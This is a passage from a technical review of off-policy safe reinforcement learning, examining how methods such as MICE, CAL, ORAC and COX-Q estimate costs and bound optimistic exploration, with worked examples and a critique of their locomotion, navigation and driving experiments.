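In the velocity tasks, Li and colleagues use five critics with 25 quantiles each and drop the lowest five quantiles for cost and the highest two for reward. In the navigation tasks they drop none, because too much trimming can hinder learning when rewards and costs are rare. Instead, the agent raises its cost estimate with a CVaR over the upper half of the quantiles, much as WCSAC does. In the driving tasks they trim reward but not cost, so only the velocity tasks test dropping the lowest cost quantiles.

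Predicted quantiles can miss rare costs. With 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at 98%. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a collision and no other cost, the true value of every predicted quantile is zero, and so is their average. The loss functions used in practice reduce this effect, but the critic still has limited ability to represent very rare accidents.

Pooling may also hide uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Because the critics learn from the same mixture, their errors become correlated, and Li and colleagues warn that their estimates may be too similar for unfamiliar actions. An agent that uses disagreement between the critics to guide exploration would then underestimate its uncertainty.

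### Adding cost near remembered violations

MICE, the method of Gao and colleagues, raises the estimate near places where the agent has recently incurred a cost. It keeps a memory of unsafe states from the previous round of data collection, compressed to fewer dimensions by a fixed random projection. For a new state s, it finds the ten nearest states in the memory and computes an intrinsic cost

c_I = √(sum of ξ/(l² + ξ)),

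where l is the distance to each neighbour and ξ = 0.001. If all ten neighbours coincide with s, c_I is √10, or 3.2 before normalisation. At a distance of 0.1 from each, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. The critic's training target becomes

c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′).

The added term depends on the state, not the action, so it is the same for braking and accelerating in the same place. It raises the estimated cost of actions that lead towards remembered danger.

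The weight β follows the error of the critic. After the n-th update, the agent compares the estimate with the discounted cost of recent episodes and sets

β ← max(0, γ^n (β − α_Q × error / c_I)),

where α_Q is the critic's learning rate. An underestimate makes the error negative, which pushes β up. The factor γ^n ensures that the addition eventually disappears, so that the critic can converge to the true cost. But it also shrinks β when the critic is still too low. Take β = 1, α_Q = 0.1, c_I = 0.5 and an estimate that is 1 too low. The bracket equals 1.2, but at γ = 0.99 the hundredth update would multiply it by 0.37 and leave β at 0.44.

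Gao and colleagues built MICE on two on-policy methods, CPO and PID-Lagrangian, and ran it for ten million steps with six seeds. In four navigation and four velocity tasks, MICE had fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, with similar or higher reward. It stayed within the limit throughout in the velocity tasks. Its cost estimates were higher than the other methods' estimates, and the bias in its estimates approached zero.

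They also replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15. The reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Adding a constant tightens the limit without changing how the actions rank. This suggests that where the agent adds cost matters more than how much it adds.

Li and colleagues think the idea could work for off-policy agents, but MICE's experiments do not test this. CPO keeps each new policy close to the one that filled the memory, so the dangers stored there stay relevant, whereas SAC does not restrict its policy in this way. The memory is also empty until the agent has committed violations. For driving, where unsafe data are too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records.

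### The price of caution

Raising the cost estimate shrinks the set of policies that the agent may use. If the estimate is never below the true cost, every policy whose estimate is within the limit is safe, but some safe policies are rejected. With a limit of 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 added to the estimate, the Ant has to keep its true Q_c to at most 2.0, which means 20 violations per episode instead of 25, so it runs more slowly than the limit requires.

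Caution can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would remove it, as in McCarthy and colleagues' maze. If the gallop has a true cost of only 2 but a bound of 5.5, a high λ can keep the policy from galloping, so the bound never falls. CAL's margin shrinks in the region where the policy already operates, but this region may never grow to include the gallop.

Some methods raise cost estimates specifically for unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to the critic's loss that raises the predicted cost of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the buffer. This counters underestimates of the cost of untried actions, but it also raises estimates that were already correct. In the paper's two navigation tasks, WCSAC committed about as few violations as this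 method but earned much less reward.

Frequent updates can make excessive caution worse. Li and colleagues found that with costs of 0 or 1, CAL's usual 20 updates per environment step quickly made the policy too cautious and limited its reward, so they reduced the rate to one. This probably happens because λ and the policy change in response to a raised estimate before new data can correct it. If the bound is 0.5 above the limit, plain gradient steps at η = 0.0003 raise λ by 0.15 over a 1,000-step episode at one update per step, and by 3 at 20 updates per step. Sparse costs may not fully explain the problem, though, because Wu and colleagues used 20 updates in navigation tasks with rare costs and still obtained good rewards.

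In 2026, Li and colleagues tested CAL with the lower rate alongside ORAC, a quantile version of WCSAC, and a SAC-Lag agent with cautious cost critics. Over ten seeds in five navigation tasks, the cost estimates of all four methods were either too high or unstable, while the bias of COX-Q approached zero. Early in training, however, none of these forms of caution replaced experience of the rare costs, so the critics still underestimated the cost and the agents exceeded their limits in both training and test episodes.

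CAL's improvement over SAC-Lag varied widely across the same paper's driving tasks. Over 512,000 training steps at an intersection, CAL collided or left the road 739 times, compared with 1,755 for SAC-Lag. When overtaking on a highway, the counts were almost equal, at 1,544 for CAL and 1,570 for SAC-Lag. At a T-junction, the counts were 1,675 and 1,965. In 2,000 test drives there, CAL collided 36 times and SAC-Lag 55, but CAL also ran out of time in 17 drives, which SAC-Lag never did. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CAL differs from SAC-Lag in both its augmented Lagrangian and its cost bound, so the bound may account for only part of the improvement.

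## Exploring optimistically within a cost limit

Raising the cost estimates keeps the target policy away from actions that may be dangerous, but it can also keep the agent from learning that some of them are safe. Two off-policy methods, ORAC and COX-Q, therefore train the target policy on cautious cost estimates and collect data with a separate exploration policy that uses optimistic ones. Both methods build on Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), which shifts the mean action towards high possible reward without accounting for cost.

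### ORAC

McCarthy and colleagues added optimistic exploration to WCSAC, the method that limits the average cost of the worst cases. In their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), the exploration policy shifts the mean action along the gradient of

Q_r^UB − λ̄ Q_c^LB,

where Q_r^UB is OAC's upper bound on reward and Q_c^LB is a lower bound on cost. For the lower bound, several critics each predict the quantiles of the cost. ORAC averages each quantile over the critics, subtracts β_c times the critics' standard deviation, and then averages the quantiles that describe the worst cases. The weight on cost is

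λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q_c^LB)),

which has the same form as the fast-reacting multiplier of Wu and colleagues with their constant c set to 1.

Suppose λ = 1 and the limit d is 2.5. If the lower bound is 3.0, the weight rises to 1.5, and if the bound is 1.8, the weight drops to 0.3. But disagreement between the critics also lowers the bound. If they predict 2.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, then at β_c = 1 the bound is 1.5 and the weight is zero. ORAC then explores for reward alone, even though the average predicted cost is at the limit and the critics disagree about it.

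The length of the shift follows a preset schedule that does not respond to the cost the agent incurs. It starts at 4 standard deviations of the policy and falls linearly to zero over training, so this source of extra cost disappears by the end.

### ORAC's experiments

The main test was GuardedMaze, the maze with a short, risky route and a long, safe one. The short route crosses a square where a guard is present in either 15% or 10% of episodes, depending on the setting. Crossing costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, so the short route costs 4.7 or 3.8 on average. The long route always costs 4. An agent that only keeps its average cost under the limit of 5 can therefore take either route. McCarthy and colleagues instead apply the limit to the worst 5% of cases, in which the short route costs 20, so only the long route is allowed.

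They trained each agent ten times for 500,000 steps:

| Guard probability | Agent | Runs that settled on the long route | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

If the two agents were equally good, a gap this large in ORAC's favour would arise by chance in roughly 4% of such comparisons. The evidence on speed is weaker, because the averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps to ORAC's 230,000 at the higher guard probability, and about 250,000 to ORAC's 204,000 at the lower one. ORAC therefore found the safe route more reliably but not consistently faster. Optimism was also not the only incentive to explore the long route, because McCarthy and colleagues had placed a small bonus in a corner of the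 maze where agents got stuck in early experiments.

The gains were smaller in navigation. In PointButton1, with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, ORAC averaged 9.6 and WCSAC 11.9, with almost the same reward. When the limit applied to the worst quarter, both exceeded it, ORAC with 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4. In a simulation of a building's energy supply with occasional power cuts, ORAC's reward was higher, at −1,299 against WCSAC's −1,418, and both kept the worst 5% of episodes within the limit.

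ORAC's result in PointButton1 also depended on how optimistic the agent was. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other values of β_c and two of the corresponding constant for reward, with four runs each. All four variants exceeded the limit for the worst half of episodes, with costs between 10.3 and 14.3. Too much optimism about reward and too little optimism about cost both raised the cost. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that optimism about cost helps the agent collect experience needed to train its critics.

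All these costs were measured in evaluation episodes, so the maze results do not show how often ORAC met the guard during training. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC "does not guarantee safe exploration" and aims for a safe policy at deployment.

### The direction that COX-Q explores

Li and colleagues designed Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q) to apply the cost limit to data collection itself. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, under the final title *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Before each action, COX-Q chooses the direction of the shift and then the step length. Over many actions, it also adjusts the largest shift it allows.

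The direction depends on g_r, the gradient of the upper bound on reward, and g_c, the gradient of the lower bound on cost, both taken at the target policy's mean action. If the critics' mean prediction of Q_c is above d, the agent is in a predicted unsafe region, and COX-Q starts from the penalised direction g_r − λg_c, the kind of direction ORAC follows. It then checks whether moving that way would lower the reward or raise the cost. Li and colleagues call either outcome a conflict.

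Suppose an action has two components and the policy's covariance is the identity matrix, so that inner products are ordinary dot products. Take g_r = (3, 0), g_c = (1, −1) and λ = 0.5. The penalised direction is

(3, 0) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (2.5, 0.5).

Its dot product with g_c is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, so moving this way raises the predicted cost even though the direction includes a penalty for cost. COX-Q removes the part that points along g_c. It divides 2 by the squared length of g_c, which is also 2, and subtracts the result times g_c:

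(2.5, 0.5) − 1 × (1, −1) = (1.5, 1.5).

The new direction has a dot product of zero with g_c and 4.5 with g_r, so to first order, a shift along it leaves the cost unchanged and raises the reward. The predicted gain in reward is about 28% smaller than for a shift of the same length in the uncorrected direction.

Other values of λ lead to different outcomes with the same gradients:

| λ | Penalised direction | Dot product with g_r | Dot product with g_c | Direction after correction |
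|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | 7.5 | 2 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (−1, 4) | −3 | −5 | (0, 4) |

At λ = 2, the direction already improves both objectives, so COX-Q leaves it unchanged. At λ = 4, the penalty is large enough that exploration would lower the reward, so COX-Q removes the component that points against g_r.

In general, the corrected direction is the closest one to g_r − λg_c that neither lowers reward nor raises cost, with distances measured using the policy's covariance Σ. When the conflict is with cost, substituting g_r − λg_c into the correction gives

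g* = g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩_Σ / ⟨g_c, g_c⟩_Σ) g_c.

The corrected direction does not depend on the multiplier λ, which only determines whether COX-Q makes the correction. In the example, every λ below 1.5 leads to the same direction, (1.5, 1.5).

This correction, which removes the part along g_c, leaves nothing if an action has only one component and both reward and cost increase with it. The Ant has eight torques, so there are seven independent directions in which cost stays constant to first order. Even so, the reward and cost gradients line up once a policy has settled at a positive λ, so what remains after the correction comes mostly from the difference between the optimistic bounds and the estimates that trained the policy.

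Other methods resolve similar conflicts when they update the policy. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* manipulates the reward and safety gradients, and *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where, near the cost limit, a step that improves reward also raises cost. These corrections change the target policy's parameters and can affect its actions in every state. COX-Q corrects a single action without changing the target policy, so the correction affects learning only through the data.

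### A conflict that cannot occur

Li and colleagues' first lemma lists four cases: no conflict, a conflict with reward, a conflict with cost, and a conflict with both. The last case is empty. Let g = g_r − λg_c be the penalised direction. Its squared length is

⟨g, g⟩_Σ = ⟨g_r, g⟩_Σ − λ⟨g_c, g⟩_Σ.

If g lowered the reward, the first term on the right would be negative. If g also raised the cost, ⟨g_c, g⟩_Σ would be positive, and subtracting λ times it could not increase the total. The squared length would then be negative, which is impossible. So for any gradients and any λ ≥ 0, a penalised direction can worsen at most one of the two objectives.

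An implementation can therefore leave out the fourth formula, which subtracts multiples of both gradients. Each remaining correction is also safe to apply alone. Removing a conflict with cost leaves the part of g_r that is independent of g_c, and this part cannot lower the reward to first order. Similarly, removing a conflict with reward cannot raise the cost to first order.

### Two versions of the safe region

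When the mean prediction of Q_c is at or below d, the main text of the COX-Q paper sets the direction to g_r, so the agent explores for reward alone. The pseudocode in the appendix uses g_r − λg_c instead. The two versions differ most for a well-trained policy. When g_r = λg_c, the first version moves the action in the direction that raises cost fastest, while the second gives no direction. A replication should follow the version in the code that Li and colleagues released.

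They justify the first version with the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, which say that a constraint that is not binding has a multiplier λ of zero. But the constraint applies to Q_c averaged over states, so the Q_c of a single state does not show whether it binds. An Ant that uses its full allowance of 2.5 may have a Q_c of 1.5 while it accelerates from a standstill and 3.0 while it runs. The average can still be exactly 2.5, with a positive λ that applies in both states. Extra cost during acceleration would raise that average, so it cannot be ignored just because Q_c is low there.

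The version in the pseudocode keeps the penalty but does not correct for conflicts. In the example with λ = 0.5, the agent would follow (2.5, 0.5) in the safe region and accept the rise in cost. In both versions, only the length of the step can limit cost in safe regions.

### The length of the step

COX-Q first calculates the full step η, which would take the exploration policy to the edge of its trust region, the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the target policy. It then compares two quantities based on the critics' mean prediction of Q_c:

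- the room, r = d − Q_c, which is how far the predicted cost at the mean action lies below the limit
- the slope, s = ⟨g_m, g*⟩_Σ, which is how fast the predicted cost rises per unit of step, where g_m is the gradient of the mean prediction.

If the slope s is negative, the agent takes the full step η. If s is positive and there is room r under the cost limit, the step is the smaller of η and r/s. If s is positive and there is no room, the step is zero.

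Suppose the cost limit is 2.5, the critics predict a cost of 2.3, and the slope is 0.8. The predicted cost can rise by only 0.2 before reaching the limit, but a full step of 0.5 would raise it by 0.4, to 2.7. COX-Q therefore cuts the step to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 2.5. If the slope were 0.3, the full step would raise the predicted cost by only 0.15, so the agent would take it.

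The calculation treats Q_c as linear, so it can miss a sharp rise. When the Ant is well below its speed threshold, a slightly harder push may have almost no effect on cost. With a slope of 0.1 and 0.2 of room, the rule allows any step up to 2, which could carry the Ant past the threshold. The agent also samples its action around the shifted mean, and the rule leaves no room for this noise.

### When the corrected direction leaves cost unchanged

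The rule for direction can produce a direction in which the rule for step length allows no movement. In an unsafe region, correcting a conflict with cost gives a direction along which the lower bound has zero slope. If the mean prediction has the same gradient as the lower bound, its slope s along that direction is also zero, and the step is then zero by Li and colleagues' second lemma. The agent therefore calculates a cost-neutral direction such as (1.5, 1.5) but does not move along it.

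The optimisation problem in the paper is to find the longest step that keeps the predicted violation as small as possible. If cost does not change along the direction, every step gives the same predicted violation, so the solution is the full step rather than zero. In the appendix, the authors explain that they chose zero as a precaution when the limit is already exceeded, but the lemma in the main text also applies it when cost is below the limit.

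In practice, the two gradients usually differ because the lower bound includes the critics' disagreement and covers only the upper quantiles of the cost, while the step rule uses the mean prediction. For the direction (1.5, 1.5), a mean gradient of (1.1, −1) gives a slope of 0.15, so the step is zero in an unsafe region. A mean gradient of (0.9, −1) gives a slope of −0.15, and the agent takes the full step. A small change in the critics can therefore switch the exploration step between zero and its maximum.

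Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem near the optimum. As g* approaches zero, its sign fluctuates from step to step, and the shift amounts to extra noise. They limit this noise by shrinking the trust region when recent costs are high, but the jump at zero slope remains for any trust region of positive size.

### Why a bound on each step is not a bound on the episode

Even with perfect critics and a linear Q_c, the step rule does not keep data collection within the limit. Q_c measures the cost of taking the current action and then following the target policy. Because the agent explores again at the next step, and at each step after that, the rule always leaves out the effect of later exploration.

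Suppose the Ant's target policy breaks the speed limit in 2.3% of its steps, so Q_c is 2.3. An exploratory push raises the probability of a violation in the current step by 0.2 and has no effect on later steps. The rule accepts the push because its Q_c, 2.5, does not exceed the bound. At the next step, the target policy's Q_c is still 2.3, so the rule accepts another push for the same reason. If the agent pushes at every step, it breaks the speed limit in 22.3% of them, or 223 times per episode instead of the permitted 25.

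The performance difference identity, with its factor of 100 at γ = 0.99, shows how strict a bound on each step would have to be. To use up a room of 0.2 and no more, the cost advantage must average at most

(1 − γ)(d − J_c) = 0.01 × (2.5 − 2.3) = 0.002,

where J_c is the discounted cost of the target policy. With a slope of 0.8, this allows a step of 0.0025 instead of 0.25. Alternatively, the agent could take the longer step in about one of every hundred states. COX-Q has no such rule for sharing the allowance among steps.

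When a push makes later states more dangerous, the step rule limits further exploration. For example, a faster Ant has a higher Q_c, which leaves less room for the next push. However, the rule cannot account for costs that the agent has already incurred.

### Adjusting the trust region from recent costs

COX-Q's third mechanism uses the cost that the agent has actually incurred. The agent averages the cost of recent steps in the replay buffer and adjusts δ, the permitted KL divergence. The intention is to widen the trust region while the recent cost is below the limit and narrow it when the cost is above. A rule that does this is

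δ ← δ + ρ(d − recent cost),

where ρ is a learning rate and δ stays between zero and a maximum. The printed equation does the opposite. It chooses δ to minimise δ × (d − recent cost), which makes δ grow when the cost is too high. The same expression is correct for the multiplier λ, which should grow with the excess.

The two costs must also be on the same scale. The Ant's average cost per step is at most 1, so it can never exceed the converted limit of 2.5. It must be either compared with the per-step allowance of 0.025 or multiplied by 100 before it is compared with 2.5. The choice affects how fast δ changes. If the Ant commits 45 violations per episode, the excess is 2.0 on the discounted scale, and plain gradient steps at Li and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0001 lower δ by 1 in 5,000 updates. On the per-step scale, the excess is 0.02, and the same change takes 500,000 updates.

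This mechanism uses measured costs, so it can detect the cost that accumulates from exploring at every step, which the step rule misses. But it detects that cost only after the violations have happened, and like λ, it can react late.

The adjustment can also reduce only the behaviour gap. If the target policy is over the limit, λ and better cost estimates have to bring its cost down. Until they do, the high recent cost keeps δ near zero, and the agent collects data with almost no optimistic exploration. For this reason, Li and colleagues switched the adjustment off in their driving tasks, where the limit was close to zero. The agent was over that limit throughout training, so the adjustment would have ended exploration.

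### Optimism for exploring, caution for learning

An algorithm can assume a low cost when choosing an exploratory action and a high cost when training the policy because the two estimates have different consequences. The target policy may repeat an action thousands of times after deployment, so relying on an underestimate of its cost is dangerous. An exploratory action produces one record, from which all the critics can learn.

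For the untried gallop, the critics' cost predictions have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. CAL's bound of 5.5 is above the limit of 2.5, which can keep the agent from ever trying the gallop. An agent that explores using one standard deviation below the mean tries it, because that value is 1. If the true cost is 2, the critics' predictions move towards 2, and the target policy can start to gallop. If the true cost is 6, the lower value also rises above the limit, and the agent stops galloping.

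In the second outcome, the agent still has to violate the constraint to learn that the behavior is unsafe. Optimism is justified only if the critics learn quickly from what happens. When costs are rare, a few safe gallops may make the critics agree on a cost estimate that is too low, so their uncertainty shrinks before the agent has experienced a violation.

ORAC uses the optimistic cost estimate for both the direction and the weight λ̄, whereas COX-Q uses it only for the direction. Suppose that moving towards the gallop raises the mean predicted cost by 1 per unit of step and the critics' standard deviation by 0.5. Ignoring the restriction to the upper quantiles, the lower bound changes by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 at β_c = 3, the value Li and colleagues use, so the move appears to reduce cost. COX-Q's step rule then checks the move against the mean prediction, which ORAC does not do. Because the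 mean rises, the agent does not move if it is in an unsafe region, and moves only as far as the cost limit allows if it is in a safe one.

### Dependence on the critics

Every part of this construction except the adjustment of δ relies on predicted costs. If the true Q_c is 2.7 and the critics predict 2.3, COX-Q treats an unsafe state as safe. It skips the correction for conflicts and calculates that the cost is 0.2 below the limit when it is actually 0.2 above. An error in the gradient can be worse, because if the sign is wrong, a step that raises cost appears to lower it, and the rule allows the full step length.

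A cautious target policy does not remove this problem. The step rule uses the mean prediction rather than an upper bound, so it has no margin for error. An upper bound would provide one, but it would also block the exploration of uncertain actions that the method is designed for.

For early training, when the critics have little data, Li and colleagues suggest combining COX-Q with a learned model of the environment or with reachability analysis, which works out from which states an agent can still avoid danger. They also suggest keeping the critics diverse, for example by adding a different fixed random function to each one, so that their disagreement is a better guide to where data is missing.

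Better critics may also replace some of the exploration. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) trains critics that each predict both reward and cost, and measures how the two predictions vary together. It uses this relationship to make the reward estimate less pessimistic while keeping the cost estimate cautious. In PointButton2, CarGoal2 and CarButton2, COP-Q earned returns comparable to ORAC's without optimistic exploration, and its episode costs settled below or close to the limit. The method depends on a stable estimate of how the predictions vary together. In tests on walking robots with a safety signal of only 0 or 1, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and its training became unstable for two of the robots.

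## What experiments show about exploration and cost estimates as causes

According to the conference abstract of *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, violations in off-policy learning are "caused by the cost-agnostic exploration and the underestimation bias". The paper's experiments test the first cause more directly than the second, because they vary exploration while keeping the critics the same.

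Li and colleagues trained three agents with identical quantile critics. The first sampled actions from its policy without optimistic exploration. The second explored as ORAC does, and the third was the full COX-Q, which limits the exploratory shift according to predicted and recent costs. They compared the three on four tasks from the velocity and navigation families. They also compared COX-Q with other algorithms on four velocity and five navigation tasks, using the same ten random seeds for every method. On three driving tasks, they used a single seed because training took so long.

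This design does not quite match the claim about cost-agnostic exploration. ORAC takes cost into account by subtracting a penalty for predicted cost, though its estimate is optimistic. The first agent, whose only exploration is SAC's sampling noise, comes closest to ignoring cost when it explores. Unlike OAC, none of the three pursues reward alone in every state. The comparison therefore measures how much optimism adds to the training cost, with and without a bound.

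### Running robots

In the velocity tasks, both forms of optimistic exploration raised the training cost, while COX-Q's bounds kept it near or below the limit. The three agents had the same critics, so the difference must come from exploration, including its later effects through the replay buffer. This comparison is the best evidence that exploration can cause violations during training.

In these tasks, COX-Q's test cost soon fell to nearly zero, while its training cost stayed near the limit. With a limit of 25, the behaviour gap is therefore almost 25 and the target excess almost −25. Exploration caused nearly all the remaining violations, and the target policy's cost was so low that exploration could add almost 25 before the training cost exceeded the limit.

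Li and colleagues point out that the target policy was this cautious partly because the critics drop their lowest cost quantiles. COX-Q then widens its trust region as long as recent costs are below the limit, so exploration uses up whatever room the target policy leaves under that limit. If the target policy had committed 25 violations per episode, the same adjustment would have shrunk the exploratory shift towards zero. COX-Q can explore this much within the limit only because its cost estimates make the target policy cautious.

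COX-Q differs from ORAC-style exploration in its direction, its step length and its adjustment of the trust region, and no experiment removes these one at a time. The adjustment probably contributed most to controlling the training cost, because it is the only one of the three that responds to measured costs, and a limit on each step cannot keep a whole episode within bounds. This would also explain why COX-Q controlled the training cost best in the middle and late phases, when the adjustment had measured costs to respond to.

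The COX-Q paper gives two limits on violations per episode, 25 in its appendix and 5 in its main text, and how well COX-Q complied depends on which was used. A training cost of 20, for example, would meet the first limit but be four times the second. The limit was more likely 25, since the appendix lists that value among the settings and cites earlier work for it. Under either limit, the finding that optimistic exploration raised the cost still holds.

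The comparison with other algorithms is less informative. Li and colleagues attribute the higher training costs of the baselines to unregulated optimistic exploration, but only one of the four off-policy baselines, ORAC, explores optimistically. Any higher costs in the other three (CAL, Worst-Case SAC and the version of SAC-Lag with cautious critics) must have another cause. On the Humanoid, the baselines' costs were close to zero because none of them learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold.

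### Navigation

In the navigation tasks, the three agents performed similarly. Neither adding optimistic exploration nor bounding it noticeably changed the training cost. The agents still exceeded their limits early in training, so optimistic exploration cannot be the main reason for those violations.

Li and colleagues found that COX-Q detected a conflict between reward and cost in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% in PointPush1. They offer two explanations. Reward and cost are on a similar scale in these tasks, so neither gradient dominates the other. Both signals are also sparse, which leaves most gradients close to zero and their directions close to random. An exploratory shift in such a direction adds noise without consistently pushing the robot towards danger.

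However, the count relies on the critics' predictions. If a cost critic has not yet learned to predict a rise in cost for driving into a hazard, COX-Q detects no conflict. A low count early in training could therefore mean that reward rarely led the robot into danger, or that the critics failed to predict the rise in cost when it did.

The timing of the violations suggests that inaccurate cost estimates caused them. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the agents exceeded the limit in both training and test episodes. Test episodes contain no exploratory shift, so the target policy itself exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than the way the agent explores, is the major bottleneck in tasks with sparse costs.

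The agents' settings make that conclusion plausible. In navigation, λ starts at 0.001, and the agents add Wu and colleagues' quadratic penalty. With λ this close to zero, an agent is penalised for cost only if its critics' cost estimate exceeds the limit, so an underestimate can remove the penalty.

Still, the ablation cannot prove that underestimated costs caused the violations. All three agents had the same critics, so the experiment shows the effect of changing exploration but not the effect of improving the cost estimates. Even with perfect estimates, an untrained policy would commit violations while it learned to steer around hazards. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to correct the cost estimates without changing exploration, for example by training the critics in advance on recorded accidents. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest replaying informative steps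 more often so that the critics learn from rare costs sooner.

### Driving

The driving tasks use SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which the surrounding cars react to the agent. The agent chooses its acceleration and steering every quarter of a second. Depending on the task, it has to overtake a slow car on a two-lane highway, or turn left across traffic at an intersection or T-junction without traffic signals. If it collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side, it receives a cost of 10 and the drive ends. The drive also ends if the car has not reached its goal within 60 seconds.

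Li and colleagues set the limit to 0.01 per drive, which allows one such event in a thousand drives. They chose this nearly impossible limit to keep the agent in predicted unsafe regions throughout training, where conflicts between reward and cost are frequent. The table gives the number of collisions and departures from the road over 512,000 training steps:

| Agent | Optimistic exploration | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
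|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORAC-style | yes | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | yes, bounded | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |
| SAC-Lag | no | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| CAL | no | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | no (on-policy) | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events than the ORAC-style agent. Both agents use quantile critics, so the difference in how they explore is the most likely reason. At the T-junction, the ORAC-style agent crashed or left the road about once every 33 seconds of driving, and COX-Q about once every 71 seconds.

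CAL had fewer events than COX-Q in all three tasks. The difference was 7% or 8% in overtaking and at the T-junction, but COX-Q had 52% more events at the intersection. SAC-Lag, which has neither optimistic exploration nor CAL's cautious cost estimates, had slightly fewer events than COX-Q in overtaking and more in the other two tasks. Bounding the exploration thus removed most of the extra accidents, but collecting data without optimistic exploration was safest in these runs.

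The on-policy agent had the most accidents, although its behaviour policy and target policy are the same. It learned slowly and drove badly for longer. Exploration is therefore only one source of accidents during training, and a method that learns from fewer drives can be safer overall even if it explores more dangerously.

After training, each agent made 2,000 test drives. The table gives the number of collisions, with the number of timeouts in brackets:

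| Agent | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAC-style | 97 (887) | 18 (12) | 28 (86) |
| COX-Q | 99 (0) | 12 (0) | 21 (5) |
| SAC-Lag | 194 (2) | 33 (0) | 55 (0) |
| CAL | 186 (1) | 23 (1) | 36 (17) |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 331 (0) | 183 (0) | 195 (0) |

The ORAC-style agent collided about as rarely as COX-Q when overtaking, but it failed to reach its goal in time in 44% of the drives. COX-Q had roughly half as many collisions as CAL in overtaking and at the intersection, and almost no timeouts. But none of the agents met the limit of one event per thousand drives. COX-Q came closest at the intersection, where its 12 collisions and 2 departures from the road amounted to seven events per thousand drives.

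COX-Q therefore had more accidents (collisions and departures from the road) than CAL in training and fewer afterwards. At the intersection, it had 384 more during training and 10 fewer per 2,000 test drives. If the test rates continued after deployment, COX-Q would take about 77,000 drives to make up for its additional training accidents at the intersection, about 16,000 at the T-junction and 2,700 in overtaking. A developer with a large fleet could reasonably prefer COX-Q, while one training a single vehicle on a public road could prefer CAL.

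### Why the driving results are hard to attribute

COX-Q and CAL differ in their critics as well as in how they explore. COX-Q predicts the whole distribution of costs, while CAL predicts averages and adds a margin. This difference may explain COX-Q's better test results, especially since the ORAC-style agent, which also has quantile critics, collided less than CAL too. It may also explain why COX-Q had more accidents during training. The driving experiments include no agent with COX-Q's critics but without optimistic exploration, the comparison that made the locomotion results convincing.

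Even the comparison between COX-Q and ORAC depends on a reconstruction, because McCarthy and colleagues had not released their code and Li and colleagues had to write their own version. For the velocity and driving tasks, Li and colleagues found no settings that made the original design stable, so they rebuilt it on their own quantile critics. This change isolates the effect of exploration better, but the results may not reflect how the published ORAC would perform. They also ran CAL without its original randomised ensemble and with far fewer updates per step than Wu and colleagues used.

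The near-zero cost limit also changes how COX-Q explores. Its step rule normally lets predicted cost rise somewhat if there is room under the limit. In driving there is almost never room, so COX-Q shifts an action only if the critics predict that the shift will lower the cost. Some of its advantage over ORAC may come from exploring less often. The trust-region adjustment was also switched off in driving, so these experiments don't test the mechanism that probably mattered most in locomotion.

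The counts leave out the 5,120 warm-up steps. The simulator runs 128 cars in parallel, so each car drives for 40 steps, or ten seconds, during warm-up. If every car crashed once, that would add 128 events, equal to 17% of CAL's total at the intersection. The omission probably affects all the off-policy agents equally and does not change their ranking.

The largest uncertainty comes from the single seed. Two thousand test drives measure one trained policy fairly precisely, but they do not show how much the driving would change if the agent were trained again. The 7% difference in training accidents between COX-Q and CAL could easily disappear or reverse with another seed. The gap between COX-Q and the ORAC-style agent is more credible because it is large and appears in all three tasks.

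### How test costs and averages hide violations

In the velocity tasks, the robot trained with COX-Q almost never exceeded the speed threshold during testing, but during training it did so nearly as often as the cost limit allowed. Reporting only the test cost would leave out this difference.

The test cost at the end of training also says nothing about how the agent reached that point. Suppose an Ant has a cost of 200 in each of its first 100 training episodes and a cost of 5 in each of the next 900. Its final policy is well within the limit of 25. Its average over all of training is

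(100 × 200 + 900 × 5)/1,000 = 24.5,

which is also within the limit. Yet the Ant exceeded its limit eightfold for 100 episodes, and committed 17,500 more violations in them than the limit allowed. The quiet episodes later on do not undo those violations, but in the average they cancel them out.

A curve of training cost over time would show the period when the agent violates the constraint, unless the curve averages over too many episodes or omits the warm-up. A curve of test cost at the same points in training would also show whether the target policy itself exceeds the limit, as it did early in the navigation tasks.

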